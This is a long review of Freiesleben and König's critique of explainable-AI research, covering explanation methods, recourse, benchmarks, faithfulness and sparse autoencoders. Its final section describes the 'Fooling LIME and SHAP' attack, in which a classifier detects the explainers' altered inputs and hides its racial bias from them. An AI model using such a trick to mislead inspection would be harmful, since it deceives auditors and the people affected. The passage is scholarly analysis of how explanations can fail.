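# Freiesleben and König's critique of misconceptions in explainable AI research

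## The paper, its authors and its eight charges

*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) is a position paper by the philosopher Timo Freiesleben and the machine learning researcher Gunnar König. It criticises research on explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that develops methods for helping people understand how machine learning models behave. Freiesleben and König describe eight misconceptions they see in this research. They object mainly that researchers keep proposing explanation methods without saying what anyone should use them for, and then advertise the methods with attractive pictures or with benchmarks that only seem relevant.

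### Why the field exists

A machine learning model learns from examples how to turn an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a probability of repayment. Many models have so many parameters that nobody can tell from reading them why an input leads to a particular output. In his dissertation, *If Interpretability Is the Answer, What Is the Question?*, König (2023) describes why this opacity troubles people. Scientists cannot find out what the model has learned about the world. People who receive an unfavourable decision cannot easily contest or change it, and fragile or unethical behaviour is harder to expose.

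Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, retells the case of a model for predicting death from pneumonia that assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed care most urgently would have given them less of the treatment that had kept them alive. Testing the model's accuracy on past records could not have revealed the danger, because the prediction was correct for those records. Lipton argues more generally that people ask for explanations when the score that developers optimise differs from what matters once the model is in use.

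Some researchers have responded by building models simple enough for a person to follow, such as a short list of if-then rules. Others keep the opaque model and apply a separate procedure to explain it afterwards, an approach called post-hoc explanation. All the methods described next are post-hoc.

### The methods under discussion

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), which König co-authored, gives a hypothetical example in which a bank's model rejects a loan application from a 32-year-old with a yearly income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account.

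LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, would make many altered copies of her application, record the model's output for each, and fit a simple linear formula to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula's coefficients indicate which features mattered for applications like hers. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, also gives each feature a number. It takes the gap between her score and the model's average score and divides it among age, income and account balance, so the numbers add up to the gap. Methods that score features this way are called feature attribution methods.

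A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. In the example, the model *f* gives the applicant *x*₀ a score *f*(*x*₀) below the bank's threshold *t*. The explanation is a nearby point *x*′ for which *f*(*x*′) ≥ *t*, and the bank tells her to raise her balance to $14,000. Advice on how to get a better decision is called recourse.

Permutation feature importance concerns a whole dataset rather than one applicant. The analyst shuffles one column, such as income, so that each applicant receives somebody else's income, and measures how much the model's error grows. If the error hardly grows, the model's predictions depended little on that column.

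The two remaining methods are most familiar from image recognition. A saliency heatmap colours each pixel of an image by how much a small change in it would affect the model's output. Lipton warns that such a map holds only locally, so moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. In activation maximization, a researcher picks one unit inside a neural network and adjusts an image step by step until that unit responds as strongly as possible, hoping that the result shows what the unit detects. Lipton describes an experiment in which dog faces appeared all over the image, probably because the network had been trained on many animal pictures.

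### The authors

Freiesleben and König both finished dissertations at LMU Munich in 2023. In *What does explainable AI explain?*, Freiesleben (2023) sorts explanations by whether they state an association or a cause, and by whether they concern the model or the phenomenon it predicts.

Philosophers of science call the thing someone wants explained the explanandum, and what the explanation cites to account for it the explanans. If the explanandum is the model's output for the rejected applicant, her account balance may be a good explanans, because a higher balance would have changed the output. But the balance may explain very little about whether she would in fact repay the loan, since she could borrow $10,000 from a relative, deposit it, and pass the model's threshold without becoming any more likely to repay. For this reason, Freiesleben and his co-authors argue that recourse should help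 people improve their qualification rather than game the model.

In his dissertation, König lists the unclear explanandum as the first of three challenges for the field. He argues that nobody can define "interpretability" because the word covers several incompatible goals, and that researchers should separate these goals and work out the requirements of each. His external reviewer, Zachary Lipton, had made a similar complaint in 2016. Four of the five papers in Freiesleben's dissertation also appear in König's. König's includes new ways of computing feature importance, so the critique comes from people who propose explanation methods themselves.

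According to their university pages, Freiesleben is now a postdoctoral researcher in Tom Sterkenburg's project on the epistemology of machine learning at LMU's Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy, and König is a postdoctoral researcher with Ulrike von Luxburg at the University of Tübingen. The Munich centre's research overview lists Freiesleben's current subject as benchmarking, a practice he and König criticised in their 2023 paper.

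### Publication, tone and concessions

Freiesleben and König posted the paper on 7 June 2023 and presented it at the first World Conference on eXplainable Artificial Intelligence, held in Lisbon from 26 to 28 July. The bibliography dblp lists it at pages 48 to 65 of the first volume of the proceedings. The conference audience was therefore the group the title addresses, people who already work on XAI. Freiesleben and König assume that these readers want the field to succeed.

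The paper's tone is less formal than usual for a proceedings volume. Freiesleben and König illustrate the misconceptions with caricatures that deliberately exaggerate how XAI researchers argue, and they decline to name any paper that commits the faults. This spares colleagues embarrassment, but sceptical readers cannot look up an offending paper to judge whether the description is fair.

Freiesleben and König acknowledge that good XAI research exists and limit their charge to what the abstract calls "significant parts" of the field. They also grant that many of their points are not new.

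### What the paper takes from earlier critics

The oldest of the borrowed points is that XAI lacks a clear problem formulation. When Lipton surveyed the literature in 2016, he found papers that called their models interpretable without defining the word. He concluded that the term was ill-defined, rather than based on a shared but unwritten definition, and that the claims therefore had a "quasi-scientific character". Even whether linear models are easier to understand than neural networks, as is commonly believed, depends on the definition, since a linear model with thousands of inputs can be harder to follow than a compact network. Lipton asked anyone offering post-hoc explanations to set a clear objective and then show evidence that the explanations achieve it. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey from 2026, still reports no formal definition of either "explainability"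 or "interpretability".

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, supplied the rule that the evaluation must match the claim. They objected that researchers judged interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it", and they proposed three levels of evaluation:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts the explanation to work in its real setting, for example with doctors making diagnoses.
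- Human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task and often lay people, who might have to predict the model's output from the explanation.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people at all, only a formal proxy such as the number of features in the explanation.

A researcher who claims that a method helps doctors has to test it with doctors, or at least on a closely related task. If the claim is only to have found a sparser model of a type that earlier experiments validated, the researcher can reasonably rely on the proxy without testing human subjects.

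The warning that post-hoc explanations can mislead comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that if an explanation always agreed with the model, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and if it is wrong a tenth of the time, the user cannot tell which cases those are.

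Rudin also argues that close agreement between an explanation and a model is not enough. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program used in the US justice system to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a linear approximation of COMPAS that included race, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that this did not follow. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an approximation can use race to reproduce the outputs of a model that makes no explicit use of it. She also shows heatmaps for one photograph under two labels, "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". They look essentially the same, so a user can't learn from either one why the network would choose one label over the other.

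Rudin's logical point applies to explanations that imitate the model, as LIME's do near a single input. It has less force against counterfactual explanations, which a bank can verify by running the model once on the altered application. Rudin wants people who make high-stakes decisions to stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead, whereas Freiesleben and König suggest steps to make XAI "a more substantive area of research".

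The fourth predecessor, the philosopher Maya Krishnan, separates explaining a decision from justifying it. According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary of *Against Interpretability*, she draws a comparison with a person who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. The description may be accurate, but it gives no reason for the answer. Similarly, a complete record of the computation would show the loan applicant how the model reached its output, but not whether the bank was right to refuse her.

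Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, draws a more radical conclusion than Freiesleben and König do. She holds that people usually want interpretability as a means to another goal, such as non-discrimination, and that they can often pursue that goal directly. For instance, a regulator who suspects discrimination might compare a bank's decisions on otherwise similar applicants without interpreting the model. Krishnan therefore challenges the idea that machine learning has a "black box problem". Freiesleben and König also focus on goals, but they still consider explanation methods useful, provided that developers say which goal a method serves.

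### The eight misconceptions

The misconceptions in the left-hand column are quoted from *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* by Freiesleben and König, who reject each of these beliefs.

| Misconception | What a researcher who holds it believes |
|---|---|
| 1. "Explanation Methods are Purpose-Free" | A method can be worth proposing even if nobody has said what goal it serves. |
| 2. "One Explanation Method to Rule Them All" | A single best method could answer every question people have about a model. |
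| 3. "Benchmarks do not Need a Ground-Truth" | A score can rank explanation methods even without a known correct answer to check them against. |
| 4. "We Should Give People Explanations They Find Intuitive" | An explanation is good if its recipients find it natural and come to trust the model. |
| 5. "Current Deep Nets Accidentally Learn Human Concepts" | Units inside a neural network come to stand for concepts such as "wheel", although nobody trained them to. |
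| 6. "Every XAI Paper Needs Human Studies" | Research on explanation methods is incomplete without an experiment on people. |
| 7. "XAI Methods can be Wrong" | When two methods disagree, or someone manipulates one of them, the method itself has made an error. |
| 8. "Extrapolating to Stay True to the Model" | A faithful explanation should draw on the model's outputs even for unrealistic inputs, unlike any in its training data. |

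Some entries on the list concern how researchers should work, while the one about human concepts is an empirical claim about neural networks, which experiments could test. The entry "XAI Methods can be Wrong" seems to conflict with Rudin, who says that explanations of black boxes must be wrong. Whether the two actually conflict depends on whether "wrong" describes the number a method computes or the conclusion a person draws from it.

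Freiesleben and König state in their abstract that the unfounded parts of XAI research "are not on the decline but continue to grow". They base this on their own knowledge of the literature and do not count how often any of these beliefs occurs. A count would have required a sample of papers and a rule for deciding, for example, whether each one states a purpose. Other researchers have since gathered figures of this sort. The lack of a count matters most for the claim about growth, since the objections to the beliefs themselves do not depend on how many people hold them.

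## Why an explanation method needs a purpose, and how to evaluate it

Freiesleben and König regard the belief in purpose-free explanation as the most important of the eight misconceptions. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* they mock the usual storyline of a paper that proposes a new method:

1. Machine learning models are black boxes.
2. People need explanations, for the sake of trust, transparency, finding bugs or something similar.
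3. The researchers present definitions, theorems and code.
4. They show attractive images or plots that look just as the reader would expect.
5. They invent a benchmark, and on it their method explains far better than its rivals.

None of the last three steps refers to the need named in step 2, so a reader can accept all five steps and still not know who should use the heatmap or for what purpose.

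### A purpose in place of a definition

Freiesleben and König argue that as long as researchers have no accepted definition of "explainability" or "interpretability", only a purpose can connect a method with the real world. A purpose here is a goal that people have when they ask for an explanation. They want a method's inventors to show, or at least clearly motivate, how it serves one such goal, though it need not serve all of them.

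Freiesleben and König argue that pursuing knowledge for its own sake is not purpose enough, because without a definition nobody can tell what the knowledge is about. A theorem about a scoring formula is knowledge of the formula, and showing that the scores explain anything takes a further argument. If researchers cannot think of any situation in which a method would help its recipients, Freiesleben and König advise them to "trash the technique". Their argument gives a reason to stop calling the output an explanation, but not to discard the method, since the mathematics might still be worth having.

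### One refusal, three explanations

It is also hard to find a single best method for every question, although some hope that researchers will eventually find one, perhaps SHAP with ideal settings. In an invented example, a bank's model gives an applicant one point for each year of age and one for each $1,000 of yearly income, subtracts five for each credit card, and approves anyone with at least 55 points. A 29-year-old who earns $41,000 and holds four cards gets 29 + 41 − 20 = 50 points, so the bank refuses her. Three counterfactual explanations are true of this decision: the model would have approved her at 34, on an income of $46,000, or with three cards.

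Knowing that her age counted against her won't help a refused applicant get a loan this year, because she cannot make herself five years older. But it may be what she most needs to know to contest the refusal, since it shows that the bank treats people with the same income and the same cards differently because of their age. If the bank left age out of its explanations because nobody can act on it, it would give sensible recourse advice but conceal her best ground for complaint. Freiesleben and König use age to make the same point about Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who in 2017 presented counterfactual explanations as a way to understand decisions, contest them and obtain recourse all at once.

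A developer who wants to understand the whole model, including how it treats other customers, learns very little from the three statements, because each describes one point at which the decision flips for one person. All three would still be true of this applicant if the bank had a different model that also refused everyone over 60 and deducted 20 points from residents of a district where she does not live.

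Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, count the search for a single best method among five fallacies. The others are that models divide neatly into interpretable ones and black boxes, that a "true explanation" exists for methods to approximate, that a user study is the ultimate validation, and that explanations must aim to increase users' trust. They observe that inventors of a method often first list desirable properties and then present a method that has them. The lists for LIME and SHAP differ, so each method does well by its own standard.

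### Gaming the model or improving one's prospects

The facts about income and credit cards may not be equally useful for recourse, because their usefulness depends on what causes people to repay. A higher income probably helps people repay. The number of cards may be only a symptom, if people in financial trouble tend to open more of them. In that case, closing an unused card would game the model, just as depositing borrowed money would.

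König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, a change in the model's decision, from improvement, a change in the real condition that the model predicts. Acceptance without improvement is gaming. They compare three ways of choosing advice for a person with features *x*:

- A counterfactual explanation gives the least costly altered input that the model accepts.
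- Causal recourse, an earlier method by Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues, gives the least costly action *a* for which *P*(model accepts | *x*, do(*a*)) reaches a chosen target. The expression do(*a*) means that the person carries out the action in the world, so that a change in one feature also alters the features it influences.
- Improvement-focused recourse gives the least costly action for which *P*(person qualifies | *x*, do(*a*)) reaches the target.

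They tested the methods on four datasets with ten runs of 200 individuals each. All four were wholly or partly synthetic, because nobody can observe how the same person would have fared after a different action. On the three datasets where gaming was possible and took little effort, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse led to improvement rates close to zero. On a dataset about programming skill, the recommendations from both methods for rejected job applicants were only to polish their profiles on the code-sharing site GitHub, for instance by recording more changes to their code. The recommendations from improvement-focused recourse were to get a degree or gain experience. Where every feature was a cause of the outcome, causal recourse led to improvement only about half the time.

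The improving actions required more effort, but acceptance after improvement-focused advice hardly changed when models were refitted to the same data with similar accuracy. The refitted models usually rejected people who had followed the other two kinds of advice. These results assumed correct causal knowledge, which König and colleagues concede is rarely available in practice.

In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025), König, Fokkema and colleagues, including Freiesleben, asked what happens when many people follow the advice and the company then retrains its model. If rejected programmers use tools that generate GitHub activity automatically, activity no longer indicates skill, so the retrained model ignores it and rejects the people who followed the advice. A master's degree is likely to remain a useful signal because programmers learn something by earning it.

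They prove that, if no hidden factor influences several of the variables at once, advice can undermine itself in only two ways. It may tell people to change an effect of the outcome, such as GitHub activity. Even good advice can also undermine itself if the model or the recourse method relied on such an effect when selecting who gets which advice. In one constructed example, the model rejects only people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity, and these people tend to lack autonomy, an unobserved quality. When they return with degrees, the average degree holder is less qualified than before. Once they make up 20% of the training data, the retrained model rejects everyone with their new profile, including people who had been acceptable all along.

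The experiments used five kinds of simulated data and a college admissions setting modelled on real student records. In the admissions setting, the acceptance rate of people who had followed counterfactual or causal recourse advice fell by nearly 80% after retraining. The rate for people who had followed improvement-focused recourse did not change in any setting. However, König and colleagues deliberately made the effect easier to change than the cause, so the 80% figure illustrates how badly advice can fail when gaming is easy and does not estimate how often it fails. They advise organisations to recommend only actions that can improve a person's qualification. The loan applicant would then get advice about income and a separate explanation that mentions her age in case she wants to object.

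### From purpose to benchmark

Freiesleben and König want researchers to choose the purpose of an explanation method first and derive the evaluation from it. Researchers can then compare methods with the same purpose on the same measure. The table shows this for four purposes. "Explainee" is their word for the person who receives the explanation.

| Purpose | Explainee | What the explanation must get right | Fitting evaluation |
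|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Model developer | How the model behaves, including its faults | Study whether developers find and repair faults with its help |
| Scientific inference | Researcher | A property of the process that produced the data | Simulate data with a known property and measure how accurately and cheaply the method recovers it |
| Recourse | Person affected by a decision | What an action would do for the person's prospects | Justify criteria for good advice and check against them, or test the advice in experiments |
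| Contesting | Person affected by a decision, or someone acting for them | The model's actual grounds | Compare the stated reasons with the model's behaviour and check whether they expose challengeable grounds |

Freiesleben and König describe how to evaluate explanations used for debugging, inference and recourse. The entry for contesting follows from the 2022 recourse paper, which requires explanations used for contesting to reflect the model's rationale and to be more complete than recourse advice.

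Freiesleben and König also write that once researchers have settled on a purpose, the evaluation "follows naturally". American credit law suggests that this is too optimistic. Lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine how to check that these reasons are faithful, meaning they accurately reflect what the model did. Official guidance lets lenders pick the factors on which an applicant falls furthest below the average of people at or just above the pass mark, or below the average of all applicants.

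Suppose people just above the invented bank's pass mark average 36 points for age and 43 for income, while all applicants average 32 for age and 55 for income. The refused applicant has 29 for age and 41 for income. She falls furthest behind people near the pass mark on age, by 7 points, but furthest behind the average applicant on income, by 14. Naming age in the notice would help her contest the refusal, while naming income would help her plan. Legislators wanted the notices to serve both aims, by discouraging discrimination and educating consumers.

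Formal measures of faithfulness can also conflict. One measure deletes the features that an explanation lists and records how far the model's score falls. Another keeps only those features and records how well the score holds up. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They trace the conflict to an ambiguity in the explanations, since a list of features may mean that the decision depended on them or that they were enough to produce it. Knowing how people will use the list narrows the choice of measure, but someone still has to justify choosing among the measures that remain.

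Freiesleben and König sort the work that remains into four kinds of question, which call for different expertise:

- Conceptual questions ask which purposes matter and what makes something an explanation at all.
- Technical questions ask how to express the concept formally and compute it efficiently and correctly.
- Psychological questions ask how to present an explanation, which biases people bring to it, and whether it achieves its purpose.
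- Social and ethical questions ask whether to give an explanation in the first place, and what risks it carries when the stakes are high.

A single paper may stay within one kind of evaluation. But Freiesleben and König would disregard a formal method that lacks a conceptual foundation, revise a sound method that fails to guide people, and dismiss a successful method that serves a morally questionable purpose.

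### What could serve as the right answer

In ordinary machine learning, a benchmark compares a model's predictions with known correct answers, called the ground truth, such as the label "dog" for a photograph of a dog. Nobody has such a label for the correct explanation of why a network recognised the dog. Freiesleben and König see two honest responses: researchers can give up benchmarks in favour of qualitative evaluation, or they can define success by the explanation's purpose. They complain that many researchers instead score other methods on the property their own method optimises, which turns the benchmark into "advertisement space".

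In medical imaging, researchers often ask an expert to outline the tumour and then measure how well a heatmap overlaps with it. Biecek and Samek object that for some problems no expert can draw such an outline, and that several explanations may be equally valid. A mismatch may also come from the model. If a network recognises tumours by a hospital's stamp in the corner of the X-ray, an accurate heatmap highlights the stamp and fails the test. Expert outlines can therefore help a developer debug a model using an explanation method already proved reliable, but they are a poor test of the method. Biecek and Samek make an exception for highly controlled settings.

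Testing explanation methods on synthetic data avoids relying on expert opinion. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes datasets whose makers know which features are related to the outcome because they created the relation themselves, for example by adding artificial lesions to real brain scans. This ground truth suits scientific inference, where a researcher wants to learn which features carry information about the world. Many popular methods fail on such datasets because they also highlight suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the outcome but help the model cancel noise. Haufe and colleagues concede that no artificial dataset covers all realistic conditions, so success on one only partly validates a method, though a clear failure can refute a general claim about it.

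A developer or a person contesting a decision instead wants to know what the model responded to, rightly or wrongly. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, build a ground truth for this question. They start from artificial pictures of birds, remove one part *S*, such as the wings, and take the drop in the model's score, *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *S*), as the part's true importance. The training data include birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures resemble ones the model has seen. They made versions with silhouettes, time series and tables, and tested nine explanation methods, though not every method on every kind of data. On a similarity scale where 1 is perfect, the best score was 0.38 for silhouettes, 0.52 for time series and 0.98 for tables.

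The gradient, which measures the sensitivity to small changes that a saliency heatmap displays, got the near-perfect score. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues had defined true importance for tabular data as the change in output when a feature drops by one hundredth of its range, which is almost the same quantity. SHAP, which instead divides the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the features, scored 0.60. Even a benchmark with a ground truth can therefore favor a method that shares its definition of importance, so users still have to ask whether that definition fits their purpose.

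Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, argues that the ground truth does exist and is the true causal model of the system in question, though that model is hard to find. Karimi groups the field's questions into six kinds, about data, models and individual decisions, and offers two theorems. The first is that anyone who has the true causal model can answer all six accurately and completely. The second is that any other causal model gives a wrong answer to at least one.

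The theorems prove less than they seem to, because Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as the one that the true causal model gives, and assumes for the second theorem that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions. Karimi presents the true model as an ideal that researchers can approximate but rarely reach, and grants that how much causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on the stakeholder's objective, so the explanation's purpose still matters. The loan applicant who wants recourse needs to know about causes in the world, such as whether holding many cards leads people to default. If she wants to contest the refusal, she needs to know only about causes inside the lending model, which anyone able to run it can investigate by changing the inputs.

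### From a score to a conclusion

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) later examined what a benchmark score can establish. Their rule, which borrows from the theory of psychological testing, is that a measurement *M* supports an inference *I* only together with additional assumptions *A* (*M* ∧ *A* → *I*). They ask researchers to state the inference they intend, list the conditions that would make it valid, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

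Their main example is ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs. Researchers can infer from a test score how a model would do on new images of the same kind only if the test data are independent of the model, randomly drawn from one population, and numerous enough. Conclusions about image classification in general also require similar results on other datasets and an argument that the task and the metric represent what people mean by classifying images. When other researchers recreated ImageNet using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better, but not about how often they will be wrong elsewhere.

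The paper is about predictive models, but the same test is useful for explanation methods, where even rankings are unstable. On Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' bird silhouettes, LIME ranked last on the similarity measure and first on the other two. We can't infer from these results that LIME is better or worse in general, let alone that it would help a developer find a fault.

### When a paper needs human participants

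Freiesleben and König reject the demand that every XAI paper include an experiment. They distinguish what counts as an explanation of a phenomenon from which explanation is good for a particular person. For example, it takes conceptual analysis to decide whether "you would have been approved at 34" explains a bank's refusal, or the applicant's risk of default, and an experiment to find out whether she understands the sentence. They argue that the conceptual work has to guide the experiments, because there are unlimited possible "explanations" to test. They also see no need for participants when a method merely estimates a defined quantity, since speed and accuracy are then enough to compare it with other estimators.

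Biecek and Samek add that reviewers who insist on user studies can make advanced methods for developers hard to publish. A study may also recruit the wrong people, such as inexperienced medical students for a method meant for expert radiologists. They would call a method good if it brings a measurable benefit to its intended audience.

The argument for requiring user tests is that plausible explanations often fail to help. Haufe and colleagues cite studies that found no correlation between whether explanations were provided and how well people and AI performed together, and one in which people accepted the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. They take this as a reason not to rely on human judgement alone, but it is also a reason to include people, because researchers could not have discovered these failures by formal analysis. Freiesleben and König endorse tests that measure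 whether people perform a task better with an explanation. Such tests show directly whether the explanation serves its purpose, whereas asking participants if it seems right gives weak evidence.

The exemption is narrower than it first appears, because Freiesleben and König's own test for a debugging method is a study with developers. Under Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule, which also applies here, researchers who claim that a method helps someone have to test that claim on people.

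In the hard case of recourse, Freiesleben and König accept a careful conceptual justification in place of an experiment, and the two recourse papers rely on one. Their simulated applicants carry out every recommendation exactly, at a cost the researchers set. Real applicants may misunderstand the advice, be unable to afford it or give up halfway, and researchers cannot learn from a simulation how many will. If every paper may leave the experiment with real applicants to someone else, nobody may ever run it, so reviewers have a fair reason to keep asking for it.

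## What an explanation can truthfully say about a model

A study with participants can show whether an explanation helps people, but not whether it accurately describes the model. A doctor may feel well informed by a heatmap highlighting a tumour even if the network based its diagnosis on something else. The remaining misconceptions in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* concern what explanations reveal about a model and what people can conclude from them.

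### Convincing explanations and actual reasons

Freiesleben and König object when researchers present heatmaps in a way that implies people can trust a model because it uses the same parts of an image that a person would. Like Krishnan, they distinguish explaining a decision from justifying it; an explanation does both only when the model's actual reasons were good. One of their examples is a program that "explains" a prediction with no access to the model beyond that prediction. Given a photograph and the label "wolf", such a program could highlight the ears and muzzle, and it would do the same whichever model had produced the label.

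Fitting explanations to human intuition can make them less faithful to the model. If a network recognises tumours by the hospital's stamp on the X-ray, a faithful heatmap will highlight the stamp and look like a mistake. Researchers who keep the method that produces more natural heatmaps will then discard the one that revealed the network's fault.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) follows Jacovi and Goldberg in contrasting faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. It also cites a simple check by Adebayo and colleagues: if randomising the model's weights doesn't change the method's output, the method explains nothing about the model.

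An experiment from November 2026 separates the two properties. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothes onto unrelated photographs and trained networks to name the garment. In some versions they added a shortcut, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually gave away the answer. They then tried to make the networks rely on the garment instead. One method penalised a network during training when its saliency map highlighted anything outside the garment. Another trained it on extra pictures that showed only the garment.

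Correcting the maps raised the share of importance on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the shortcut no longer matched the answer, accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points. The garment-only pictures raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but changed the maps less.

Dembinsky and colleagues also measured faithfulness by altering the features that each explanation ranked highest and checking whether the network's output changed early and strongly. With the most reliable corner square, combining all the training methods improved accuracy and plausibility, but faithfulness fell. They suggest that the training changed the maps more than it changed the model. An uncorrected network's maps could be very faithful because they highlighted the square.

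This experiment changed the networks, whereas Freiesleben and König criticise how researchers design and advertise explanation methods. The images were also artificial. Still, the experiment shows that explanations can come to match human expectations much better while the model's behaviour hardly changes, so a good match is poor evidence of faithfulness.

The same problem affects language models that explain their own answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies in which people often found these explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. Freiesleben and König concede that people, too, often justify their actions without giving, or even knowing, their real reasons, but they want to hold XAI to a higher standard.

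### Concepts in single units and in combinations

If a network reasoned with human concepts, a faithful explanation could also be intuitive. Some researchers hope for this because they think early layers of a network detect edges, later layers detect wheels or wings, and all that remains is to find out what each unit represents. Freiesleben and König give three main reasons for doubt. First, dropout, a common training technique, spreads information across many units by randomly switching units off so that the network cannot rely too much on any one of them. Second, disabling a unit that seems to represent wings hardly changes a bird classifier's predictions. Third, people share concepts partly because they have to communicate, which nobody trains a classifier to do.

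Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, turned the second reason into a test. Under this test, part of a network represents a concept only if it becomes active when the concept is present and removing or manipulating it also removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. He applied the test to network dissection, a method by David Bau and colleagues that compares the image region a unit responds to with the region people have labeled as a concept. Bau and colleagues counted a match when the overlap exceeded 4% of the two regions' combined area, and even their best examples reached only about 30%. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". When the researchers later removed units, performance on the affected class fell by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case.

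Freiesleben is less sceptical about whether networks learn human concepts at all. Engineers can reuse parts of a trained network for new tasks, so it must have learned something general. Other researchers found that a network relied on the colour red to recognise fire engines. But adding noise that people cannot see can make a network mistake a panda for a gibbon, which suggests that it also uses features people do not. He concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts but do not store the human ones in individual units. This claim is narrower than the misconception's heading suggests.

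Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more hopeful. They want researchers to study networks as biologists study organisms, by identifying working parts and experimenting on them. They expect many of these parts to be spread over several units. Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck the label "phone" on it. Researchers explained the error by finding individual units in CLIP that respond to both pictures and written words.

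CLIP is therefore some evidence against Freiesleben and König, even for single units. But their point about communication applies less to CLIP than to a network that only sorts photographs into categories, because CLIP learned from text that people wrote for other people.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts in combinations of units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite the activity *x* of many units as a sum, *x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *zₘdₘ*, in which only a few of the numbers *z* are nonzero at any time. Each *d* is a direction, meaning a particular mixture of units, that researchers hope corresponds to one concept. If they succeed, this would weaken the broader pessimism about concepts, though it would not refute the claim about single units.

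Some recent evidence supports the method. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz and colleagues (2026) match the features of sparse autoencoders to concepts that people have marked in images, allowing several features to match one concept. In a second test, they change an attribute of the image and check whether the matched features respond as expected. Both tests reliably distinguish trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

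Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some far more frequent than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, although all four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data.

They also trained autoencoders on a real language model while forcing each direction to stay close to a random starting point. These constrained autoencoders scored almost as well as normal ones when another model described what their features responded to (0.87 against 0.90). They also did about as well at targeted edits (0.73 against 0.72), such as making the language model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

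Directions kept "close to random" could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to around 0.6. They present their results as a criticism of the usual evaluations, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) also finds that common scores often fail to separate a trained language model from one with random weights, although some features clearly do come from training.

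The evidence mostly supports Freiesleben and König on single units in image classifiers. The question is open for combinations of units, because a direction can respond to a concept, and even allow useful edits, without being one the model uses.

### Fooling LIME and SHAP

Several researchers have shown how to manipulate explanation methods, and some have concluded that the methods are wrong or unreliable. Freiesleben and König reply that an explanation has to be simple while the model can be arbitrarily complex, so no explanation can capture everything about the model. They write that methods "describe the formal aspects they describe". If LIME misses something, another method may reveal it.

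The best-known attack comes from Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. It exploits the fact that both methods send altered copies of a person's data to the model, and that these copies often look unlike any real person. A dishonest developer can therefore build a classifier *e* out of two others:

- *e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *x* looks like real data, where *f* is the biased classifier.
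- *e*(*x*) = *ψ*(*x*) otherwise, where *ψ* is a harmless one.

In one test on criminal justice data, *f* used only race to label defendants as high or low risk, and *ψ* used an invented feature unrelated to race. Slack and colleagues trained a third classifier to recognise the altered copies. They report that the standard versions of LIME and SHAP then failed to identify race as an important feature, although race alone determined the decisions about real defendants.

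On Freiesleben and König's view, LIME correctly summarised how the classifier treated the altered copies, for which race was irrelevant. The mistake was to conclude that race did not matter for real defendants. This reading also removes most of the apparent conflict with Rudin, who calls explanations wrong when they do not match the model they imitate.

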